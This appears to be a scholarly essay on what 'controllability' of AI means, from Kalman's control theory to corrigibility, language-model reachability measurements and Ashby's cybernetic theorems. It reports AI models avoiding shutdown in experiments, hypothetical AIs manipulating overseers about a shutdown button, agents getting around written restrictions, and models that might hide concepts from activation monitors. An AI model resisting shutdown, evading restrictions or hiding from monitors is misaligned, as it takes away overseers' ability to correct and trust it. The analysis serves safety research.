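Correcting an AI means moving it from any state that may actually occur into any one of a set of acceptable states. If being switched off is acceptable, a working switch is enough. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls shutdown "a brute form of correction", but it also asks what an AI should do if the shutdown signal arrives when it has half finished a building. If the AI stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down what it has built, parts of the AI may have to keep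 running for hours or days. Nayebi's model would count the AI as safely off in the first case, even if a crane were still moving.

Correction can also come too late. Suppose an error doubles every hour and people can undo it while it is no larger than 8. An error of 1 leaves them three hours, and an error of 4 leaves them one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a state controllable with a given delay if a safe choice of actions exists despite that delay, and rates each state by the longest delay for which this holds. A safeguard that uses this rating tends to steer the system towards states where people, or the safeguard itself, have more time to respond. This sense of "controllable" is much closer to prevention than to Kalman's sense.

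For obedience, it is enough that people can choose the output, since orders are usually about results. The cart whose actuator shifts only its position fails the rank test, but the operator can still move it to any position she chooses. If its velocity is 3, she can even hold it in place by applying −3 at every step, but she can never shut it down, because it moves off at its old speed as soon as she stops pushing. She can always stop the machine with the scratch memory, but if its output is x1, the only value she can obtain is zero.

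Only the demand to be able to steer a system to any state at all requires Kalman controllability, and few people make that demand. Anyone who did would have to care about every internal variable separately, including those that don't affect anything the machine does. Yampolskiy comes close when he requires that people be able to set any values in the system.

### Machines that resist

A cart doesn't push back when its operator pushes it. An AI that favours staying on might, and the input then acts on something that chooses its own response. Suppose that people choose u, and the machine sees u before it chooses v:

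x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + v(k)

If the machine's input v is always zero, people can bring the state from 3 to 0 with one input. If the machine acts to keep the state at 3 and is as strong as they are, it can cancel their −3 with +3, and the state stays at 3. If people can instead change the state by up to 2 per step and the machine by only up to 1, they can bring it down to 2 or less in one step, to within 1 of zero in the next, and keep it there. They still can't force it to be exactly zero, because the machine chooses its input after they do.

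The rank test for the input u gives the same answer in all three cases. Once the machine resists, people need a policy that works however it responds. Prevention has the same structure, with the machine in place of the disturbance. Passing Kalman's test would therefore not show that people can shut down or correct a machine that resists.

Designers can address an AI's resistance by influencing what the AI aims for, which they cannot do with a gust of wind. Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as corrective intervention. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must preserve their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems. Much of this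 serves to keep people's means of intervening in working order, which Kalman's definition assumes by treating B as fixed.

They expect an AI to resist shutdown by default because an AI that maximises almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying on. Rewarding the AI for shutting down can remove this incentive, but the size of the reward has to be set carefully. Suppose the AI scores 10 if it carries on undisturbed, and there is an even chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. It can manipulate them to reduce that chance to 10 per cent, but it then scores only 9 if it carries on. If it scores nothing for shutting down, it will manipulate them, because that gives it an average score of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 5 for leaving the button alone. A reward for shutdown removes this incentive only if it is above 7.75. But if the AI can also manipulate them to raise the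 chance of a press to 90 per cent, with the same deduction if it carries on, a reward above 10.25 will make it try to get itself shut down. The smaller the deduction for manipulation, the closer the reward has to be to 10.

Soares and colleagues also examined a rule that keeps adjusting the reward so that the AI expects the same amount whether it is shut down or carries on. Such an AI does shut down when someone presses the button, but it won't give up any reward, however small, to make sure that the machinery it builds also obeys the button. It also has a reason to manipulate the button. If a coin toss gives it 10 on heads and nothing on tails, it will build an arm that presses the button on tails, because the rule then compensates it with the 10 it would have got on heads. They concluded that no solution existed yet.

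*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses a different approach, giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes human control it switches itself off instead of doing harm. This could lead to the second kind of manipulation, in which the AI behaves badly to make people press the button, though the paper argues that the problem is not so serious.

Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution for a game between an AI and a person who can switch it off. The AI has five aims in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi proves that the AI will wait for approval whenever it can, which isn't surprising, since waiting earns the reward with the largest weight. The hard part is building a real AI with these priorities. Another theorem helps a little by showing that in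 a single round the probability of failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in the AI's learned rewards and planning. If an attacker has modified the AI, however, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever stop being corrigible.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An AI can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good on average, for example if the person at the switch approves the wrong actions. It can also be beneficial without being corrigible.

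People disagree about how much an AI would resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers only shutdown when the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. This is a narrower requirement than controllability to the origin, which covers every state. He argues that the usual case for expecting resistance needs further assumptions. An AI may have many goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, could outweigh its interest in staying on. A catastrophe would also frustrate many of the goals it might have.

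Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an AI will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press. One condition is that the AI cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this condition. He compares the problem to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks, and explains the dog's behaviour by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences.

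Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown have given mixed results. In the study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to answer more problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad replies that nothing harmful was at stake, and that in another team's tests resistance disappeared when the models were told how to comply. These results don't establish that an AI would resist when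 it mattered most, but they do show that engineers can't assume the system they are controlling is passive.

Li and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem. The AI agents they tested often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another route to the forbidden goal, treating the restriction as a preference someone had expressed in conversation. The restriction was part of the same text as the task. An agent that can get around a written restriction may still be unable to affect a switch outside its software.

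### Aims that nobody has formed yet

The defence is strongest when it concerns what people will want in future. A machine that did exactly what people wanted in 1800 would not satisfy many people today. The value-loading definition in Yampolskiy's list leaves the choice of values until "later on". Chin and colleagues likewise count being unable to re-set goals as a way of losing control, even if the old goals are still being achieved.

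If one well-meaning person chooses the target, extra reachable states can't make her worse off, because everything she could choose before is still available. If she doesn't know what she will want, any state she gives up may turn out to be the one she needs, so she can rule out regret only by keeping every state within reach. She must also be able to reach every state from wherever she is, since she may change her mind more than once. Wet concrete fails this second condition, because it can take almost any shape at first but can't be reshaped once it sets. Kalman's definition describes the kind of freedom she wants, since it requires that a system can be moved from any starting state to any target state.

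But people know something about their future aims. They are unlikely ever to want a particular number in the ten-millionth internal variable of a machine. A goal can also be a set of states, and reaching one state in each set requires much less than reaching every state. If a system has 100 states in ten groups of ten, and people will only ever care which group it is in, then being able to reach one state in each group serves them as well as being able to reach all 100.

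The more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes one well-meaning person has the controls. A careless or malicious person with the same controls can reach everything she can. *Beyond Control* attributes the existential concerns about AI to people or organisations who control it with motives that may not match the public interest, rather than to AI being inherently out of control.

So it can be worth making a state unreachable even though people might later want it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they will want to use the state, for a gain of 1 unit, and a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody will wrongly take the system there, for a loss of 1,000. The expected gain is 0.2 and the expected loss is 1, so they are better off if nobody can reach it. If the loss were only 100, the expected loss would be 0.1, and they should keep the state available. Nobody has reliable figures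 like these for advanced AI, but the example shows why uncertainty about future aims can't by itself justify an unlimited reachable set.

People can soften this conflict by dividing the inputs. Let x(k+1) = x(k) + u1(k)·u2(k), where one person chooses u1 and another chooses u2. Together they can bring the state to any value in a single step, but if either chooses zero, the other can't move it. This protects against one careless or malicious person while still letting the two reach any state they later agree on. It doesn't help when both are wrong, and it lets either of them block a correction that the other rightly wants to make.

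### Is more control always better?

In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) questions an assumption he finds in Bostrom and Russell, that people should want as much control over AI as possible. He sets control theory aside and treats control as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include whether a thing follows a person's wishes, how well she understands it, whether she can monitor it, how precisely and easily she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. Control can also be more or less robust, as when a skilled driver keeps control of her car in bad weather and a poor one doesn't. Someone may therefore gain control in one respect and lose it in another.

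Nyholm's main objection is moral. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, but controlling another adult is usually bad in itself. If an AI is an extension of its users' agency, controlling it resembles self-control, and a military unit that keeps its AI systems under control shows a kind of virtue. Nyholm sees a "control dilemma" if an AI were a person, or represented one as a very humanlike robot might. Complete control over it would be wrong or would symbolise something wrong, but giving up control might be dangerous. He doubts that robots will become persons, and he recommends not making them humanlike without a very strong reason.

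Vacek replied in 2023 that, as Chin and colleagues put it, limited yet considerable control is desirable. On this view, complete control over what an AI does, down to the timing and exact result, would defeat the purpose of delegating work to it. Considerable control over another person isn't always wrong either. Employers and teachers rightly have it within the limits of their roles, which don't extend to an employee's religion or a pupil's friendships.

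Complete control in this debate resembles the last row of the table, and considerable control resembles the middle rows, limited to results that people have good reason to choose. If Vacek is right, an AI could be uncontrollable in Kalman's sense and people could still have all the control over it that they ought to want. This doesn't fully answer Nyholm, because the power to switch off a person at will would be objectionable even if no one had any other power over them.

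### How far the defence goes

As with Yampolskiy's claim about complete control, an argument that uses "control" to mean the power to steer an AI towards any aim doesn't confuse the two senses, provided that its conclusion uses the word in the same way. If an AI isn't controllable in this sense, there are some aims that people can't steer it towards. This doesn't settle whether it will do harm or whether people can switch it off.

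For shutdown, correction and obedience, the defence shows only that people need to be able to reach certain states or outputs. An author who claims that people can't do so must show that those particular states or outputs are out of reach, for instance because the AI can disable its switch. A failed rank test shows this only in special cases, such as reaching exact rest in a linear plant whose matrix A is invertible. The charge of equivocation therefore holds against any argument that goes from "people can't steer AI everywhere" to "people can't stop it" or "people can't be safe from it" without such evidence.

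## What do measurements of controllability in language models show?

Since 2023, researchers have measured which outputs people can get from actual language models. Uncontrollability arguments usually lack such evidence. The measurements also show that a low controllability score has little to do with danger.

### A conversation as a control system

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In control terms, the state is the context, all the text the model is currently working from. The input is the prompt, and the output is any feature of the reply chosen for measurement, such as its length or formality. Each reply is added to the context and so affects later replies.

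The rank test doesn't apply to language models, because they aren't linear and have no matrices A and B. If the state is the whole conversation, every chat model also fails Kalman's definition for a trivial reason. A conversation only grows, so no input can take it from its tenth turn back to its second. That failure is no reason to call a model dangerous. Researchers therefore study the output, and especially the reachable set, which contains every output that some allowed input can produce from a given starting state.

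### The first attempts

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether a person can steer a chatbot into any state by choosing prompts. They considered only "meaningful" sentences as targets, defined as sentences that someone could make by cutting up, completing and combining text from the internet. This excludes gibberish, which makes up almost all possible sequences of tokens, but not false or harmful text.

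They call a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is a starting token from which the model will almost certainly produce that sentence in finitely many steps. Kalman's definition requires every target to be reachable from every start, whereas this one requires only one suitable start for each target. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the user chooses the starting token, so it acts as the input. For chatbots, they use a definition closer to Kalman's, in which a user can start from any context and make its last few tokens whatever she wants.

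Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable, but their conclusion depends on a postulate. They postulate that a well-trained model, considered as working on meanings instead of exact wordings, effectively turns each meaning into exactly one other and leaves none out. They call this "the most fragile element" of their analysis and say that testing it would take experiments on an infeasible scale. The experiments they ran tested whether a model can judge the meaning of a sentence.

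Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured reachability directly. They took short passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose a target token for each. They then searched by computer for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of passage-target pairs if at most a fraction ε of the pairs lack a working prompt of k tokens or fewer.

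| Target token | Share of targets reached with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in Wikitext | over 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model rates likeliest | over 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46.43% in Falcon-7b |

The three models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The figures are lower bounds, since a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists. Among the targets in the last row that the search reached, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

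Bhargava and colleagues infer that a low probability before prompting does not guarantee that an output is outside the reachable set. This matters more for preventing outputs than the 97 per cent figure does. Even if a developer sees that a model almost never writes a certain thing in ordinary use, another prompt may still produce it.

They also proved a result in the opposite direction for a single attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. If the text already in place pulls the layer's output far enough away from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, provided that the numbers representing each prompt token are limited in size. The pull needed to rule out a target grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts leave fewer targets provably out of reach. Such a proof for a whole model would be useful to someone who wants to prevent an output, but this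 one covers only one layer.

### How GenCtrl estimates the reachable set

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), a team from Apple and two universities, moved from single tokens to whole replies. They call a model controllable on a set of outputs if, after some fixed number of turns, the set of outputs people can reach from each starting context equals that set. The controllable set contains the outputs that people can reach from all starting contexts. Because it is hard to test every context, they also define an α-controllable set, which contains the outputs that people can reach from at least a share 1 − α of the contexts.

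Some outputs, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, vary continuously. A model can produce only countably many texts, so they can't cover every possible score. The method therefore counts a target as reached if the output is within a margin γ of it, and divides the range into N bins. It also excludes any bin that random inputs reach with probability below a threshold p.

To estimate a reachable set, a tester fixes a starting context, draws inputs at random from a distribution she has chosen, runs the conversation for t turns and measures the result. She does this m times and counts everything within γ of an observed result as reachable. The number of trials has to satisfy

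m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)),

where δ is the chance of error that she will accept. The reasoning is short. If random inputs reach a bin with probability at least p, then m trials all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

The bound doesn't depend on any assumptions about how the model works. When formality is divided into ten bins and p and δ are both 0.05, it requires 104 trials. Cheng and colleagues repeated such an estimate 200 times on the language model Gemma3-4B and found that the guarantee held. About 40 trials would have been enough in that case.

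To estimate the controllable set, the tester repeats the procedure from k randomly chosen contexts and keeps the outputs that appear in all of them. k must be at least ln(ε·δ_C)/ln(1 − α), where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ_C is the share of the error allowance set aside for choosing contexts. In the experiments, α was 0.1, and ε and the total error allowance were each 0.05. If δ_C is half of that allowance, the tester needs 64 contexts and 198 trials from each, or about 12,700 conversations for one task.

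Cheng and colleagues write that this estimate has no false negatives, meaning that it never leaves out an output that belongs in the α-controllable set, but their own example contradicts this. A model starts from one of four openings, and from exactly three of them it can write a sentence of length 5. With α at 0.25, that length belongs in the set, but the algorithm keeps it only if it turns up from every opening drawn. With ε and δ_C at 0.05, the tester draws 21 openings. If the fourth opening never leads to that length, the algorithm keeps the length only when none of the 21 draws is the fourth opening, which has a probability of about 0.2 per cent. A finding of "controllable" is therefore better supported than one of "not controllable", which may only mean that the output was not reached from a few contexts.

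### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, the user asked a model for a story with a given level of formality. Another program scored the reply, and the user then told the model the requested and measured scores and whether the reply had been too formal or too informal. Conversations lasted up to five turns.

Without examples in the first prompt, none of the three language models became fully controllable, although the controllable set grew from turn to turn. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range by the fifth turn, and SmolLM3-3B could not. (The number before the B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, or weights.)

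The models often overshot the target instead of settling on it. In one conversation, the user wanted a formality of 96.31 per cent, and Qwen3-4B kept telling her to proceed to "the designated location", changing little except the last words. The scores stayed above 99 per cent, which still counts as reaching the target because the margin was ten percentage points.

Among Qwen models from 0.6B to 14B, larger ones could reach more of the range of formality scores. The main text of *GenCtrl* describes this as a test over five turns, but the caption to its graph describes it as a test over one. Accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller model size. Even the 14B model, given no examples, missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for replies of random formality.

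Results on one task did not predict results on another. Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when the user asked for an odd or an even number, but it could reach only 7 per cent of the range for average word length. It often produced stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma3-4B reached 61 per cent of that range but did not produce both odd and even numbers from every opening. A claim that a model is controllable therefore needs to specify the task and the kind of prompt.

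The results for images again involve both senses of control. Cheng and colleagues write in the main text that image saturation "is not controllable", but in an appendix they describe two of the image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, as "theoretically controllable" on the same task. The two models produced images across the whole range of saturation, but the correlation between the saturation users requested and the saturation they got was below 0.1.

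Both descriptions can be right if they use "control" in different senses. Kalman's sense requires only that some request produces each saturation, even if that request is for a different saturation. A user with a table of requests and results could then get any saturation she wanted. In the everyday sense, she controls the saturation only if the model produces the one she asks for.

### Safe and unsafe as the only two outcomes

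When a fine division of the outputs would need too many trials, Cheng and colleagues recommend a coarser one, for instance into safe and unsafe. This looks like a way to turn their method into a test of prevention. With two bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the formula gives

ln(0.05/2) / ln(0.99) ≈ 367.04,

so a tester needs 368 trials. If her random prompts lead to unsafe replies at least 1 per cent of the time, she will see at least one such reply with a probability of 95 per cent or more.

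The formula provides no guarantee about outcomes rarer than 1 per cent. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, 368 trials will include no unsafe replies about 69 per cent of the time. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 unsafe replies daily. Lowering p to one in 1,000 raises the number of trials required to 3,688, and lowering it to one in a million raises the number to about 3.7 million.

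In an example about toxic text, with eight bins and p = 0.001, Cheng and colleagues call for at least 2,204 trials, but their formula gives 5,073. The lower figure seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. With only 2,204 trials, the formula allows a chance of error of up to 88 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

Missing rare outputs also matters more for prevention than for steering. A user whose test misses a rare way of getting a desired style is slightly inconvenienced, but a developer whose test misses a rare way of getting a harmful reply may release an unsafe product.

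The 1 per cent refers to prompts drawn at random from the tester's distribution. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, so the figure doesn't measure his chance of success either. If only one prompt in a billion works and he finds it, he can use it every time. Bhargava and colleagues reached many of their unlikely tokens by searching for prompts with a computer instead of sampling them. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't carry over to a new distribution of inputs, and list reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a future use.

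*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap by estimating the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. Its algorithm uses the model's internal features to prioritize continuations that are more likely to be harmful, so it can prove useful lower bounds even when the true probability is extremely small. A lower bound can show that a model is not safe enough, but proving that it is safe enough requires an upper bound. Either bound would apply to only one prompt at a time.

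Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare three common ways of checking reachable sets estimated from data. They use these sets, which describe where a system may go, to evaluate safety. They show that the three methods' guarantees are formally connected but differ subtly in meaning.

### An uncontrollable model can be harmless

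SmolLM3-3B failed the formality test, so it is uncontrollable by Cheng and colleagues' definition. In practice, some users won't get a story in the tone they asked for. This is not evidence that the model will deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

Their main score, coverage, is the share of all outputs that belong to the controllable set. Suppose a model can give ten kinds of reply, one of them harmful. Coverage is 90 per cent if users can get the nine harmless kinds but not the harmful one, and also if they can get the harmful one and eight of the others. The harmful reply is prevented only in the first case, and it cannot have been prevented if coverage is 100 per cent.

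Steering a language model away from some meanings serves prevention, but improving reachability may work against it. Some writing presents reachability and prevention as if they went together. For example, *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that uses control theory to steer language models "away from undesired meanings, improving reachability and alignment".

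### Who holds the input?

Whether an output is reachable depends on which inputs a person can use. A developer can retrain the model, write standing instructions for it and filter its replies, while a user can usually only write messages. Bhargava and colleagues point out that the order of the prompt and the existing text is largely a design decision. A company's standing instructions are an input for the company but part of the starting state for its customers.

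When a model is highly controllable by its users, they can therefore also get unwanted outputs from it, unless something else prevents this. Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled adversary could steer a controllable chatbot anywhere. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark that tests how far people can direct models in several domains and at several levels of detail, also warns of misuse and recommends safety monitoring.

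*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) treats the user's message as an adversary's move. The message is the control input in *GenCtrl*, but here it is the disturbance. The paper represents the conversation as a point in a space, part of which is safe. The adversary may choose only messages within a distance ε of a reference message, so the attack model excludes users who write something completely different.

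Soatto and colleagues give the user and the designer separate inputs. The user chooses u, and the chatbot or its designer then chooses v, which may depend on both the context and u. Choosing second helps the defender, just as measuring a disturbance before acting helped the operator. The aim is to choose v so that an adversary needs as many turns as possible to reach toxic text, while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. Soatto and colleagues don't expect a computationally tractable solution for current chatbots without further assumptions, and even an optimal v might only delay the toxic text.

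They also argue that a chatbot needs to learn from toxic text to recognise and avoid it. In their idealised comparison, an adversary needs at least as many turns against a bot trained on both toxic and harmless sentences as against one trained only on harmless ones. Removing toxic text from the training data may therefore weaken the safeguard, but they did not test this experimentally.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the model, steering its internal states towards a region that a classifier labels as safe. The paper disclaims any worst-case guarantee. The training data cover only a tiny fraction of possible replies, and a state labelled safe can still lead to unsafe text after the model's later layers process it. The safeguard can still be useful if it works often enough.

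### Size and control

The results for Qwen suggest that users' power to direct a model can grow with its size, at least for formality, string length and average word length. A more capable model can therefore be more controllable in one respect. This doesn't refute Yampolskiy's graph, in which human control falls as capability rises, because the graph is about authority.

The experiments show that controllability can rise with model size, but preventing harmful outputs may become harder at the same time. A developer needs a safeguard against harmful software only once a model can write working software. On the other hand, larger models might be better at recognising harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues did not measure harmful outputs, and their language models were small by the standards of 2026, so the effect of size on prevention remains an open question.

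The trend also depends on what people measure. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how well 25 models can adjust their own activations, the internal numbers they compute while processing text. Overall scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and did not follow the number of parameters. A few of the newest models scored near the bottom. In one task, every open-weight model tested could strengthen a concept in its activations on command or suppress it to the baseline, but almost none could choose the layer in which to do so.

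In these tests a person gives the instruction, but the model makes the adjustment, so the model sets the control input. A high score could even be a problem for people who monitor activations for signs of danger, because a model that can suppress a concept on request might also be able to hide it from them.

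## Which results of control theory do limit the prevention of harm?

Some theorems that writers cite in this debate concern regulation, which means holding a quantity within bounds despite disturbances. Yampolskiy's survey includes two of these from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Regulation is a form of prevention, so an author who applies these theorems to AI can use "control" in the same sense throughout. The theorems limit what people can do about AI only if the assumptions behind them hold.

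### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented his law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a game with a table. An opponent picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response. The entry where they meet is the outcome. Ashby considered only tables in which no column repeats an outcome. If such a table has r rows and c columns, the regulator can't keep the number of different outcomes below r/c, because each outcome appears at most once per column and so can serve for at most c of the r rows.

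Suppose the weather will warm a room by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 15, and the cooler can remove 0, 4, 8 or 12. If the operator always chooses well, the room ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm. With 16 possible disturbances and 4 responses, no policy gives her fewer than four outcomes, but this does no harm if people are comfortable with all four. If they will accept only one exact temperature, she needs 16 responses.

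The law counts outcomes without distinguishing good from bad. If the cooler could remove only 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, the operator could still keep the number of outcomes to four, but those outcomes might be 0, 4, 8 and 12 degrees too warm. So having enough responses doesn't guarantee that harm is prevented.

Ashby left out tables with repeats in a column because they make the regulator's game "too easy to be of interest". Safety engineers try to create such tables. A stop button adds a column in which every entry is "off", so a single response turns all 16 disturbances into one outcome. This breaks the assumption, stated on the online reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety*, that two different disturbances lead to two different results if the regulator reacts to both in the same way.

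Ashby also gave a version of the law for tables in which each outcome appears k times in a column. With r disturbances and c responses, the minimum number of outcomes then falls from r/c to r/(kc). For 16 disturbances, 4 responses and k = 4, the minimum is one, so the law no longer rules out perfect regulation.

Pressing the button every time would make the machine useless. Suppose 12 of the 16 disturbances are harmless and 4 are dangerous. The operator needs only two responses, "run" and "stop", but she has to know which kind of disturbance she is facing. If the AI can disable the button in some situations, or if switching the AI off is itself dangerous, as with an autopilot in flight, the button's column no longer contains 16 acceptable entries.

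Ashby himself sometimes applied the law too freely. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he added that only the future could test this. But a dictator can punish many kinds of dissent with the same prison sentence, and the assumption about columns excludes such responses.

He was right that no invention can break the law, because the law concerns the possible arrangements of a table. But people have to find out a real system's table by observation. To apply the law to AI, someone would have to list what the AI might do and how people could respond, work out the result of each combination, and show that the available responses fail to prevent some harmful outcome.

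#### Regulation and steering

Ashby also explained how regulation can lead to steering. A controller has complete control over the outcome if, and only if, its regulator can hold any outcome the controller names, whatever the disturbance. In another of Ashby's tables, with five disturbances and four responses, the regulator can always obtain outcome a but not always b. If a is the only acceptable outcome, prevention succeeds even though the controller can't freely choose the outcome.

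#### Two applications from 2026

Chin and colleagues count requisite variety among the conditions for being in control. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and require the latter to match the variety of its environment. Their example of a system that lacks requisite variety is a heater too weak to warm a room during a blizzard. In Ashby's terms, that heater lacks power, which is a different fault from lacking variety. A heater with only two settings, off and ten kilowatts, may keep the room warm in a blizzard when one with a thousand settings, all below one kilowatt, may not.

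They state Ashby's law without the condition on repeated outcomes, and one of their own examples contradicts that version. They suggest that a democracy needs some way to remove leaders mid-term, but removal is a single response that works against many kinds of misconduct. Their advice to keep enough capacity in reserve is sensible, but Ashby's law doesn't prove that people will run out of it.

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the law to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. Here the AI is the regulator. They state as a theorem that complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment, and infer that an agent needs this much variety in both its outputs and its internal states to complete tasks robustly.

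Without Ashby's condition, the theorem is false. Suppose an agent has to get a server running again after any of a hundred faults, and restarting the server fixes all of them. The agent needs only one response and doesn't have to tell the faults apart. With the condition restored, the theorem would limit what AI agents can regulate, but people who wanted to restrain those agents would still need a separate argument.

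### The good regulator theorem

A second argument from cybernetics is that people can't restrain a superintelligence because they can't understand it. Its main premise is close to the title of a paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). If regulators must be models of what they regulate, and people can't model a mind far more capable than their own, they seem unable to regulate it.

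Conant and Ashby consider a system that produces events with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to each event, and the event and response together determine an outcome. They define success as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log2 p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy, measured in bits, is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same event, so its response is a function of what the system does.

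The proof starts with a regulator that varies its response to one event, so that the event sometimes leads to outcome z1 and sometimes to z2. The regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response that leads to whichever of the two is more common overall. If there is only one event, and it leads to z1 90 per cent of the time and to z2 10 per cent, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and always choosing z1 reduces it to zero. A regulator that minimises entropy therefore never produces different outcomes for the same event. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

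A regulator can easily count as a "model" under the theorem, because a function may give the same value for every input. Suppose a guard presses the stop button whatever the machine does, and the machine always switches off. The outcome has zero entropy and the guard's response is a function of the machine's behaviour, so he counts as a model of the machine even if he knows nothing about how it thinks.

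#### What the critics found

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem's proof gives the regulator the state of the system, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct, and even a device that copies its input to its output counts as a model. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, but call them "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the theorem doesn't establish what its title claims. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

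Low entropy is also a poor measure of safety. Conant and Ashby start with a better measure, by which a good regulator always brings about an event from a chosen set. Their example is a hunter who hits the pheasant however it flies. This measure covers prevention, but they explicitly switch to entropy for the theorem. A reader commenting on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that can't reliably clean them can get the lowest entropy by leaving them full every day.

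Another commenter replied that "good" only means keeping the output regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed otherwise. Wentworth pointed out that one can construct a variable whose entropy is low exactly when people get what they want. Both replies are fair, but the original theorem still doesn't concern harm. A machine that always kills everyone produces an outcome with zero entropy. The room that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm harms nobody, though its temperature has two bits of entropy.

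Chin and colleagues cite the theorem to support their claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. The claim is often true, especially when the decision has delayed effects, but it needs support other than this theorem.

#### Repaired versions

Wentworth proves a version in which the regulator does have to store a model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions while receiving some information now and more later, and storing as little as it can in between. The later information determines which task it faces, and the possible tasks vary enough that every relevant difference in what it has learned matters to at least one of them. Its memory must then be equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to each of the system's possible states.

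The wide range of tasks makes this result closer to a theorem about steering than about preventing harm. If the only question an overseer can later receive is whether to switch the machine off, she can work out the answer beforehand and store one bit. She needs to remember more if she may later have to direct the machine towards any of a thousand aims.

Virgo and colleagues prove a version that directly concerns prevention. They start from a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A regulator is good if, from at least one starting state, it and its environment stay in this set forever. An outside observer can always interpret a good regulator's internal states as beliefs, each a list of the states its environment might be in. These beliefs change consistently with what the regulator senses.

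But the beliefs may be trivial. For example, a lock that keeps a door shut has an unchanging state, which an observer could interpret as the belief that the world is in some condition the lock can withstand. Virgo and colleagues use such models to explain how simple devices can regulate well without appearing to contain a model.

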